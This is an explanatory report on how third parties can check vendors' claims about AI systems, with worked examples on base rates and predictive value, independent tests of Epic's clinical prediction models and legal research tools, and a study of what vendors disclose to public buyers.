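# How buyers, auditors and platform operators can assess AI systems they did not build

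## What does a vendor's performance claim say, and who is in a position to check it?

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence means examining an AI system that other people built. Many organisations that use AI can assess it only this way. When a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, or a university licenses a program that looks for machine-written essays, another company has already collected the data, built the product and measured how well it works. The customer receives the product with some performance claims, often a single percentage. Outside tests often produce lower figures than the vendor's own, and vendors often provide little documentation for theirs, so it matters what a claim contains and who can check it.

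Here, a vendor is the company that sells or supplies the system, whether or not it developed the underlying technology. A third party is anyone who assesses a system they did not build.

### Buyers, auditors and platform operators

Buyers have to decide whether a product is good enough for a particular job, and later whether to keep using it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a near equivalent, the "deployer", as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority. A buyer can usually read the sales material and the instructions, and can watch how the product handles the buyer's own cases. It can seldom inspect the vendor's tests or the data behind the product. Its advantage is that it knows its own cases and often learns how they turned out.

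An auditor has to decide whether to vouch that a system meets a standard, for example, or that the vendor's figures are sound. Auditors may have more technical skill than buyers, but they depend on what the audited company lets them see. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists access to information among the main challenges for the AI assurance market, along with quality, skills and innovation. BABL AI's summary of the roadmap, *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation to Build Trusted AI Assurance*, adds that auditors often cannot see the training data, the model or the company's internal governance, and that companies may resist disclosing this information, citing confidentiality or security.

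Platform operators run the app stores, marketplaces and software environments through which other companies' AI products reach their users. They must decide which products to admit, label, restrict or remove. An operator can compare many products, collect complaints about them and sometimes observe how people use them. But it usually knows less about any one product than a diligent buyer does, and has less time to spend on it.

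These roles overlap. A firm that builds a legal assistant on top of another company's language model is a vendor to its customers and a buyer from the model's developer. It may never have seen the training data either, and it may have copied the performance figures in its brochure from the developer.

### Model and system, training data and test set

That last possibility is a problem because the developer's figures describe a model, while the customer's product is a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 policy and standards documents to find out how people use the two terms. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and only 43 of an AI model, many of them vague about the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters (the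 numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Instructions, filters, data sources and settings can all change what a user gets while the model stays the same.

In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application for producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added had led the model to produce the material. Good performance can also depend on added components, and a vendor who quotes the model's score has not measured their effect.

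A hosting company may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance after compressing its parameters to save computing power or through a faulty configuration. Averages may not reveal the fault. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns of this problem. It advises evaluators to run a small trial first, compare the results with the developer's published scores, and investigate any large gap.

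Every performance figure depends on two sets of data. The training data are the examples the developer used to build or adjust the model. The test set is the examples on which someone then measured its performance, and it should contain none of the training data. A model tested on examples it was trained on can score well without being able to handle new ones, just as a student who has seen the exam paper can do well without knowing the subject.

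The word "validation" has several meanings. In the AI Act, developers use validation data to tune a system during development and "testing data" to evaluate it independently afterwards. Medical researchers use the word differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as evaluating a finished model on people from another place, period or setting, and internal validation as evaluating it on the population that supplied the development data. A vendor who writes "validated on 10,000 cases" could mean any of these, and some are much more useful to a buyer than others.

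### The six elements of a claim

Suppose a vendor advertises a program that is "95% accurate at detecting AI-written text". To understand what the vendor measured, a reader needs to know which version was tested, on what task and data, with what metric, compared with what, and under what conditions. The advertisement gives only a rough idea of the task and the name of a metric.

Unless a vendor states which version it tested, nobody can tell whether the claimed 95% applies to the product now on sale. The vendor may have tested last year's release, or a larger and more expensive version than the one in the buyer's price range. Academic papers are careless about such details despite peer review, so there is little reason to expect vendors' brochures to be more careful. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4%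 of those it could access in full stated when the evaluation took place.

A claim that a product "detects AI-written text" could refer to different tasks. The product might distinguish an essay written entirely by a chatbot from one a student wrote alone, or it might spot the student's essay after a chatbot has polished the grammar, which is probably harder. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns of companies that test narrow tasks and then advertise broad abilities. It recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. In the brief's example, high accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator but does little to support the claim that it is intelligent. The EU's AI Act similarly defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider's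 sales material is one of the places where that purpose is set out.

The buyer of the detector would want to know about the test data, including how long the documents were, what language they were in, who wrote the human ones and which chatbots wrote the rest. *Benchmarks 101* (Aspen Digital, 2025) gives a medical example of what an average can hide. Many programs that assess images of skin score highly on a widely used image collection, but when researchers tried popular ones on a test that reported results by skin tone, performance fell markedly on darker skin.

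An accuracy score may not hold beyond the questions used to measure it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes two readings of an accuracy figure. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers also need to know whether the score applies to their own work. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical questions taken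 from textbooks. Questions in a clinic are noisier and more ambiguous, so the 95% may not carry over. A larger test of the same kind would make the figure more precise but would not show whether it holds in the clinic.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If 5% of the test documents were machine-written, a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate but would catch none of the machine-written ones.

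A score can be judged only against an alternative, such as an experienced teacher reading the same essays, a rival product or the previous version. The International Network recommends such baselines because, without one, an evaluator cannot tell whether 10% on a hard test is strong or poor.

*Conditions.* The vendor may have tested the program in its slowest and most thorough mode, left out short texts, or had an employee settle the doubtful cases. Settings can matter a great deal for language models, and research papers often fail to report them too. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this "reasoning" on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on such models disclosed which setting the researchers had used. They also cite work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks,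 how testers drew out a model's abilities made much more difference than which version of the model they tested.

With all six elements included, the invented claim might read as follows. Version 4.2, at its default setting and with no human review, flagged 98% of 2,000 essays written entirely by three named chatbots and 2% of 2,000 essays by first-year students. All the essays were in English and over 300 words. Version 3 flagged 91% and 5% of the same two sets. A third party could repeat this test, and a university whose students mostly hand in 150-word answers would see that the figures do not cover its case.

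### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

The longer claim gives two figures instead of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, here 98% of the machine-written essays. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 98% of the student essays. Neither figure means much alone, because a vendor can raise one by lowering the other.

Most detectors produce a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows how moving the threshold changes the results, using data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test divides the level of a blood protein by the size of the prostate. At a threshold of 0.08, it flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer (98% sensitivity), but also 1,400 of the 1,663 men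 without it (16% specificity). At 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. A seller could truthfully advertise the 98% detection rate without mentioning the false alarms.

One common figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a system gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well a system ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women from outside the development data. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but recommendations based on those estimates would then be against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk. The researchers conclude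 that there is no AUROC above which a model can be called useful.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a vendor's default reflects someone else's judgement of that. A 10% threshold is commonly recommended for the ovarian model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A university that regards a false accusation of cheating as far worse than a missed case would want its detector to flag work only on very strong evidence.

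### The base rate

A lecturer looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct. The system's positive predictive value (PPV), rather than its sensitivity or specificity, measures this. PPV is the share of the system's flags that are correct, and it depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing the system looks for is among the cases it processes.

If the detector with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are machine-written, it flags 98 of those 100. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 documents that people wrote, which is 198. Only 98 of the 296 flags are correct, a PPV of 33%, so about two of every three accusations would be false. If half of the 10,000 documents were machine-written and nothing else changed, the PPV would be 98%.

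| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written documents | 100 | 5,000 |
| – flagged | 98 | 4,900 |
| – missed | 2 | 100 |
| Human-written documents | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| – flagged | 198 | 100 |
| – left unflagged | 9,702 | 4,900 |
| PPV | 98 of 296, or 33% | 4,900 of 5,000, or 98% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |

The product is identical in both columns, and so is its accuracy. Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula:

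PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When true cases are rare, the last term dominates, and small changes in specificity have large effects on the PPV. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.9% in the 1% column would cut the false flags from 198 to about 10 and lift the PPV to about 91%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add two correct flags and barely change the PPV.

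The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the detector is used on a new population. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes but concede that the make-up of the population can shift them. The assumption is more doubtful for AI products, since the new documents may differ from the test documents in kind as well as in proportion.

A vendor who tests on equal numbers of machine-written and human essays, as in the invented claim above, can therefore honestly report a PPV of 98% to a university that will get 33%. The vendor can measure sensitivity and specificity, and an auditor with enough access can measure them again. The base rate depends on the buyer's own documents, so the buyer is best placed to estimate it, for instance by having people examine a random sample. When a platform operator lists a product for a thousand customers,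 their base rates differ, so no single PPV in the listing could be right for all of them.

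## How well do vendors' figures hold up in independent tests?

Hospitals are unusually well placed to check a vendor's figures because their records show both what a prediction tool forecast and what later happened to the patient. Much of the published evidence concerns one company, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41.3% in 2025. Epic also builds prediction tools that run inside its software. It trains them on data from a few hospitals and offers them to all its customers, who can use them as supplied or adjust them to local data first.

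### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, was between 0.76 and 0.83, based on results at three sites.

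In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to figures that Patel and colleagues collected, 6.6% of the patients had sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 22 of them and miss about 44. It would also flag about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis.

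### Twenty-two studies of Epic's tools

Some of Epic's other tools did better. Patel and colleagues found 22 independent tests of Epic's prediction tools, published between January 2018 and August 2025 and covering more than 2.3 million patients. For each of the five tools with at least two studies, they calculated a pooled AUROC, an average that gives more weight to more precise results. The table compares these averages with Epic's own figures, with 95% intervals in brackets where they exist.

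| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled independent AUROC | Lowest and highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (death or unplanned transfer to intensive care) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.71, 0.82 |
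| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.58, 0.65 |

The reviewers concluded that the tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care had performed below Epic's reported ranges. The shortfalls varied widely. The readmission tool fell short of Epic's figure by only 0.03, and its intervals touch when rounded to two decimal places. The tool for missed appointments fell short by 0.15, but the reviewers did not count it among the three because Epic gave no interval to compare. The deterioration index matched Epic's figure almost exactly, as did a tool that predicts death in intensive care, which had an AUROC of 0.89 in its only independent study, compared with Epic's 0.90.

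Results for the same tool also varied widely from place to place. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the readmission tool scored 0.76, better than Epic's own figure. Among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. For all five tools, the reviewers attributed at least 93% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. They therefore warn that a hospital cannot use the pooled average to predict how well a tool will perform there.

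The results from all eleven sites in the sepsis analysis fell below Epic's range. But these results are not fully independent, because nine came from a single study of one hospital network, where the AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72, and the other two came from the University of Michigan.

### The second sepsis model

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022. It is a different type of model, and hospitals can fine-tune it by updating its parameters on data from their own past patients. Ninety-five healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

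Wong, first author on the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. The researchers collected the data as the model ran, starting when each system switched it on. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 (3.3%) of these visits and stays. To compare the sites on equal terms, they found the score at each site that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases and calculated the other figures at that threshold.

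| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV, counting stays | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
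| PPV, counting predictions over four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 from three sites of its own, a figure the researchers got from a video meeting with Epic staff in February 2025. The results at the four systems broadly matched it. Michigan was just below the range, Oregon was within it, and the other two were above it. Version 1 was still running in the background at all four systems, and version 2 outperformed it at each one.

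Two features of the study could have made the model look better than it is. All four health systems had fine-tuned it first, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it as supplied. The alerts were also live, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert that prompted a doctor to place those orders was therefore more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

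A test in the Boston area avoided both problems. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals. The model was not fine-tuned, and no clinician saw its scores. Its AUROC, calculated per hospitalization, was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range.

The claim was accurate, but a hospital could not have used it to work out how many alerts would be false. At 60% sensitivity, 74% to 87% of the patients whom version 2 flagged at the four systems did not develop sepsis.

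MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, because sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon. Among 10,000 stays in Oregon, about 640 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 384 of those and about 1,120 of the other 9,360 (12%). Among 10,000 stays at MetroHealth, 180 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 108 of those and about 390 of the rest (4%). The false-alarm rate at MetroHealth was a third of Oregon's, but sepsis was less than a third as common, so a smaller share of the flags were correct. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the PPV there would have been about 50%.

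The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. The model's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, and a score of 30 may not indicate the same risk at two hospitals, particularly after each has fine-tuned its own copy. The patients also differed, with 71.5% of sepsis cases at Emory beginning in the emergency department, usually within hours of arrival, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which tends to be more complex. If Michigan's sepsis patients showed weaker warning signs, the hospital would have needed a lower threshold to catch the same share of them, but it would also have had more false alarms. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than it expected. Epic suggests starting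 at 25, which would have caught more than 60% of cases at three of the four systems and fewer than 60% at Michigan.

The model caught fewer than 60% of all sepsis cases, because the 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients, who had no usable warning before sepsis began, made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, roughly 580 people. If they count as misses, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. The exclusion makes sense for testing the scores the model is meant to give, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will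 get a warning needs the lower numbers.

### Counting stays and counting predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes makes dozens of predictions about each patient, so researchers have to decide what counts as one correct or incorrect result. In the main figures from the four systems, each stay is one result. If a patient's score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, the stay counts as one correct flag, even if the warning came days early.

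Wong and colleagues also counted every prediction separately and called a high score correct only if sepsis began within the next four hours. By this measure, PPV fell to between 0.02 and 0.04. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient about to develop sepsis. AUROC also fell, to between 0.75 and 0.86.

If a patient's score stays above the threshold for the 48 hours before sepsis begins, counting by stay gives one correct flag and no false ones. Counting by prediction gives 192 high scores, of which only the 16 in the last four hours are correct. A patient who scores high for two days but never develops sepsis adds one false flag to the count by stay and 192 to the count by prediction.

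Most of the fall comes from the four-hour limit. When the researchers counted each prediction but accepted sepsis at any later time in the stay, PPV went back up to between 0.13 and 0.26. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect for version 1 in 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of these, a PPV of 7.6%. Sepsis occurred at some point in the stay in 2,253, a PPV of 31.4%, but in half of those the alert came after sepsis had begun.

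At Tufts, the same data gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when calculated by stay, but 0.62 and 4% when calculated by prediction. Tuttle and colleagues argue that calculating by stay is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms didn't count. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

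Which count is appropriate depends on how the hospital uses the score. A hospital that uses it to put patients on a watchlist can reasonably count stays. If each high score interrupts a nurse, counting predictions is closer to what staff experience, although it overstates the interruptions where the software mutes repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that muting repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. When the Tufts researchers simulated the same rule, AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

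### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucination

In law, the disputed claim was about hallucination, an error in which a language model invents facts or court cases. By early 2024, vendors of legal research software were advertising tools that first search a legal database and then pass the documents they find to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some promised "hallucination-free" citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

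Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions to suit the result. They put the questions to three commercial products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer's claim.

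LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on more than one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on a third. One of its answers included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The third product, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on just over one in six, but it gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions. Roughly half of its direct answers contained a hallucination. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

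The results contradict "nearly zero", at least on the researchers' definition. They are harder to compare with "hallucination-free citations", because the vendors often left the word undefined. A company could keep that promise in a narrow sense if every case it cited existed, even if some cases did not support the sentences that cited them. Answer length also matters when comparing the products, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which gave Westlaw's more room for at least one error.

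Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) show in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* how much error rates depend on whether errors are counted per answer or per claim. They tested eight systems that researchers, rather than vendors, had assembled from standard components. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. On questions about EU data protection law, 20.1% of answers from one of the best systems contained such a claim, but only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, because its answers averaged about 18 claims each.

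The commercial products have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises lawyers to read the Stanford-led study with that in mind. Newer tests have mixed results, and none repeats that study's task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), from a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three specialist legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% on a weighted mix of accuracy, sourcing and presentation, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the comparison included none of the market leaders.

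A test from March 2026 did include LexisNexis and Westlaw, and the results were worse. Both advertise tools that survey the law of all fifty states in minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using a compilation by US Department of Labor lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that were not in the key, while Lexis's found only 29% of the provisions that were. On a set of 24 questions, half of the Lexis tool's answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

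This comparison needs some caution, because several of the researchers had helped to build a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked STARA's apparent errors, they found 135 provisions that it had correctly identified and the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so 92% is not comparable with their 58% and 64%. A spot check on three questions found that only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right, which suggests that a corrected key would not have helped it much. A full correction could even have lowered a vendor's score, because a tool that had agreed with a wrong "no" would lose the point. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, a limit customers would face too, so the researchers had to cut most of the context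 they gave the other tools.

The underlying models are improving quickly. On Legal Research Bench, another Vals AI test, the share of questions passed in full rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that an answer earns nothing unless it meets every item on an expert's checklist, so a 55% pass rate does not mean that 45% of answers contain a hallucination. The test also gives every model the same search tools, so it measures the models and not the products that vendors build on them.

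Errors still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also describes an October 2026 case in which a federal court reviewed filings that included unchecked statements from a Westlaw AI tool. These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

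### Why independent results differ from vendors' figures

In medicine, differences between patients probably account for much of the gap between vendors' figures and independent results. When Wong and colleagues tested version 1 of the sepsis model at four health systems using the same method, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That spread is about as large as the gap between Epic's claim and the 2021 result, and version 1 met the claim in at least one of the four systems. A vendor's figure can therefore be accurate for the hospitals where it was measured without holding at another customer's hospital.

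Differences in patient population do not fully explain, however, why Epic's end-of-life tool scored lower in independent studies. Two of the three studies looked only at cancer patients, and the tool scored 0.73 and 0.71. Telling who will die is harder in a group where everyone is seriously ill. But the third study covered a much more varied group, 215,731 people aged 65 or over, and the tool scored 0.82, still below Epic's figure of 0.89.

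Vendors and independent researchers may also measure different things under the same name. Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model using a different definition of sepsis from most later studies. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and these reflect what doctors already suspect. Both choices can make a model look better in its developer's tests than in someone else's. In law, loose use of the term "hallucination" made the same kind of mismatch possible.

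Selective reporting by vendors is harder to establish. Epic's published figures come from one to three sites per tool, and when results vary this much between hospitals, a company could get a flattering number by choosing its sites well or by luck. Patel and colleagues point to differences between populations, changes over time, and models that fit their development data too closely, and do not suggest that Epic chose favourable sites. The legal market offers more direct evidence. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. Its published scores may be sound, but they cover only the companies that agreed to appear.

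Independent research could be selective in the other direction. A hospital whose staff complain about false alarms has a reason to investigate, and a finding that a famous product fails is easier to publish than one that it works as advertised. If so, the literature would exaggerate how often vendors' figures are wrong. Patel and colleagues instead suspect that their pooled figures may be too favourable, because studies with poor results may be less likely to appear or to report an AUROC, and their own inclusion rules may have removed some of these studies.

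No one has measured which effect is stronger. Favourable results do get published, as the studies of the deterioration index and of version 2 show. A preference for bad news also cannot explain why the sepsis model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals in one network, since that study covered the better hospitals along with the worse ones. But 22 studies of one company's tools and a handful of tests of legal products are too few and too unevenly chosen to show how often vendors' figures fail in general. In law the evidence also ages quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes rapidly, and that each evaluation covers only certain tools and tasks.

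## What do vendors disclose when asked, and what must they disclose?

Few AI products have had independent tests like those of Epic's sepsis models, so buyers usually have to start with what the vendor will put in writing. Vendors readily describe what a product is for but disclose much less about the data and tests behind it. The laws that could make them disclose more are narrow, contested or not yet in force.

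### Standard documents and question lists

A model card is a short report that a developer issues with a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet describes a dataset, including what it contains and who collected it, how and why. Both describe components, but most buyers are choosing a finished product.

The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* traces the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, to 2023, when vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use and staff at other agencies reported the same concerns. The group's *FactSheet for AI Systems* contains 23 questions about the product, which vendors answer in their own words. The questions cover the training data and whether the vendor obtained it legally, the test data, the system's current performance, and what errors it makes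 and when. They also cover whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study. A vendor could answer all 23 without saying which version it tested or what it compared the result with, which are two of the six elements of a performance claim.

Official question lists also advise buyers on what to do with the answers. *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, an Australian government guide from July 2026, lists signs of a good answer and points to get in writing after each group of questions. On testing, it advises buyers to ask how the supplier has tested the system for their type of use, look for evidence rather than assurances, and record what testing they expect before and after the system goes live. It also covers matters the FactSheet omits, such as who is accountable once the system is running and what happens to the buyer's data when the contract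 ends.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a 2026 guide from a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, gives less weight to paperwork. It advises governments to ask for real-world data instead of benchmarks from controlled settings, see the product working in a similar agency, and check references with other governments. Many of the questions in the Partnership's *Key questions to ask* are for the buyer's own staff, including whether they know what "good enough" performance would be for their purpose. If they don't, even a complete answer from the vendor won't be enough for them to decide whether to buy.

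### Thirty-nine completed FactSheets

The best evidence on how vendors respond is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon University. They analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

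Two researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure. They scored what vendors disclosed about intended use and its limits, internal governance of AI, training data, and evaluation.

Vendors did best on intended use. Many clearly described a job for the product, such as helping staff process building permits, but fewer than half of the FactSheets (16 of 39) got the top score.

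On training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest score, 10 got the middle score and seven got the highest. One vendor in the lowest group wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Vendors in the middle group named a type of data but rarely said where it came from. The maker of one permit-review tool said it had used past project files from municipal permitting departments for training, but did not say which municipalities, so a city could not tell whether the files resembled its own.

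Vendors were no better at disclosing how they evaluated their systems. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a metric. Other vendors gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. One vendor answered with business results, including a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. That figure may be useful to a city, but it doesn't show how many errors the faster reports contain.

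None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not repeat them or easily compare products. A private test might sometimes be more informative, such as testing a permit-review tool on another city's applications, provided the vendor described the applications and how it marked the answers. But vendors typically described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

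The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they had to match a general-purpose scale to the FactSheet's questions and other reviewers might have done so differently. A vendor could have tested its system and still scored low because it wrote little about the testing. A high score doesn't mean an answer was true, and the coalition's own review of submissions looks mainly at whether they are complete.

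It is also unclear how far the results apply to other vendors. These companies volunteered for a transparency initiative, so companies that did not may disclose even less. But the vendors knew that competitors might read their answers, so some might have told a customer more in private.

### Why vendors hold back

Competition was one of the main reasons vendors gave for withholding information. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed FactSheets, and vendors expect that anything they write to a government agency could become public under laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). "Everything's FOIAed," one told Kuehnert and colleagues. Another would not write down the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal staff worried most about this.

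Vendors have good reason to keep their instructions to the model and methods of adjusting it secret, because competitors could copy them. That reason is weaker for test results, since a competitor would learn little about how to build a product from its error rate on 500 permit applications. Legal risk and embarrassment may better explain why vendors withhold results, since a published error rate could be used in a lawsuit or a competitor's sales pitch.

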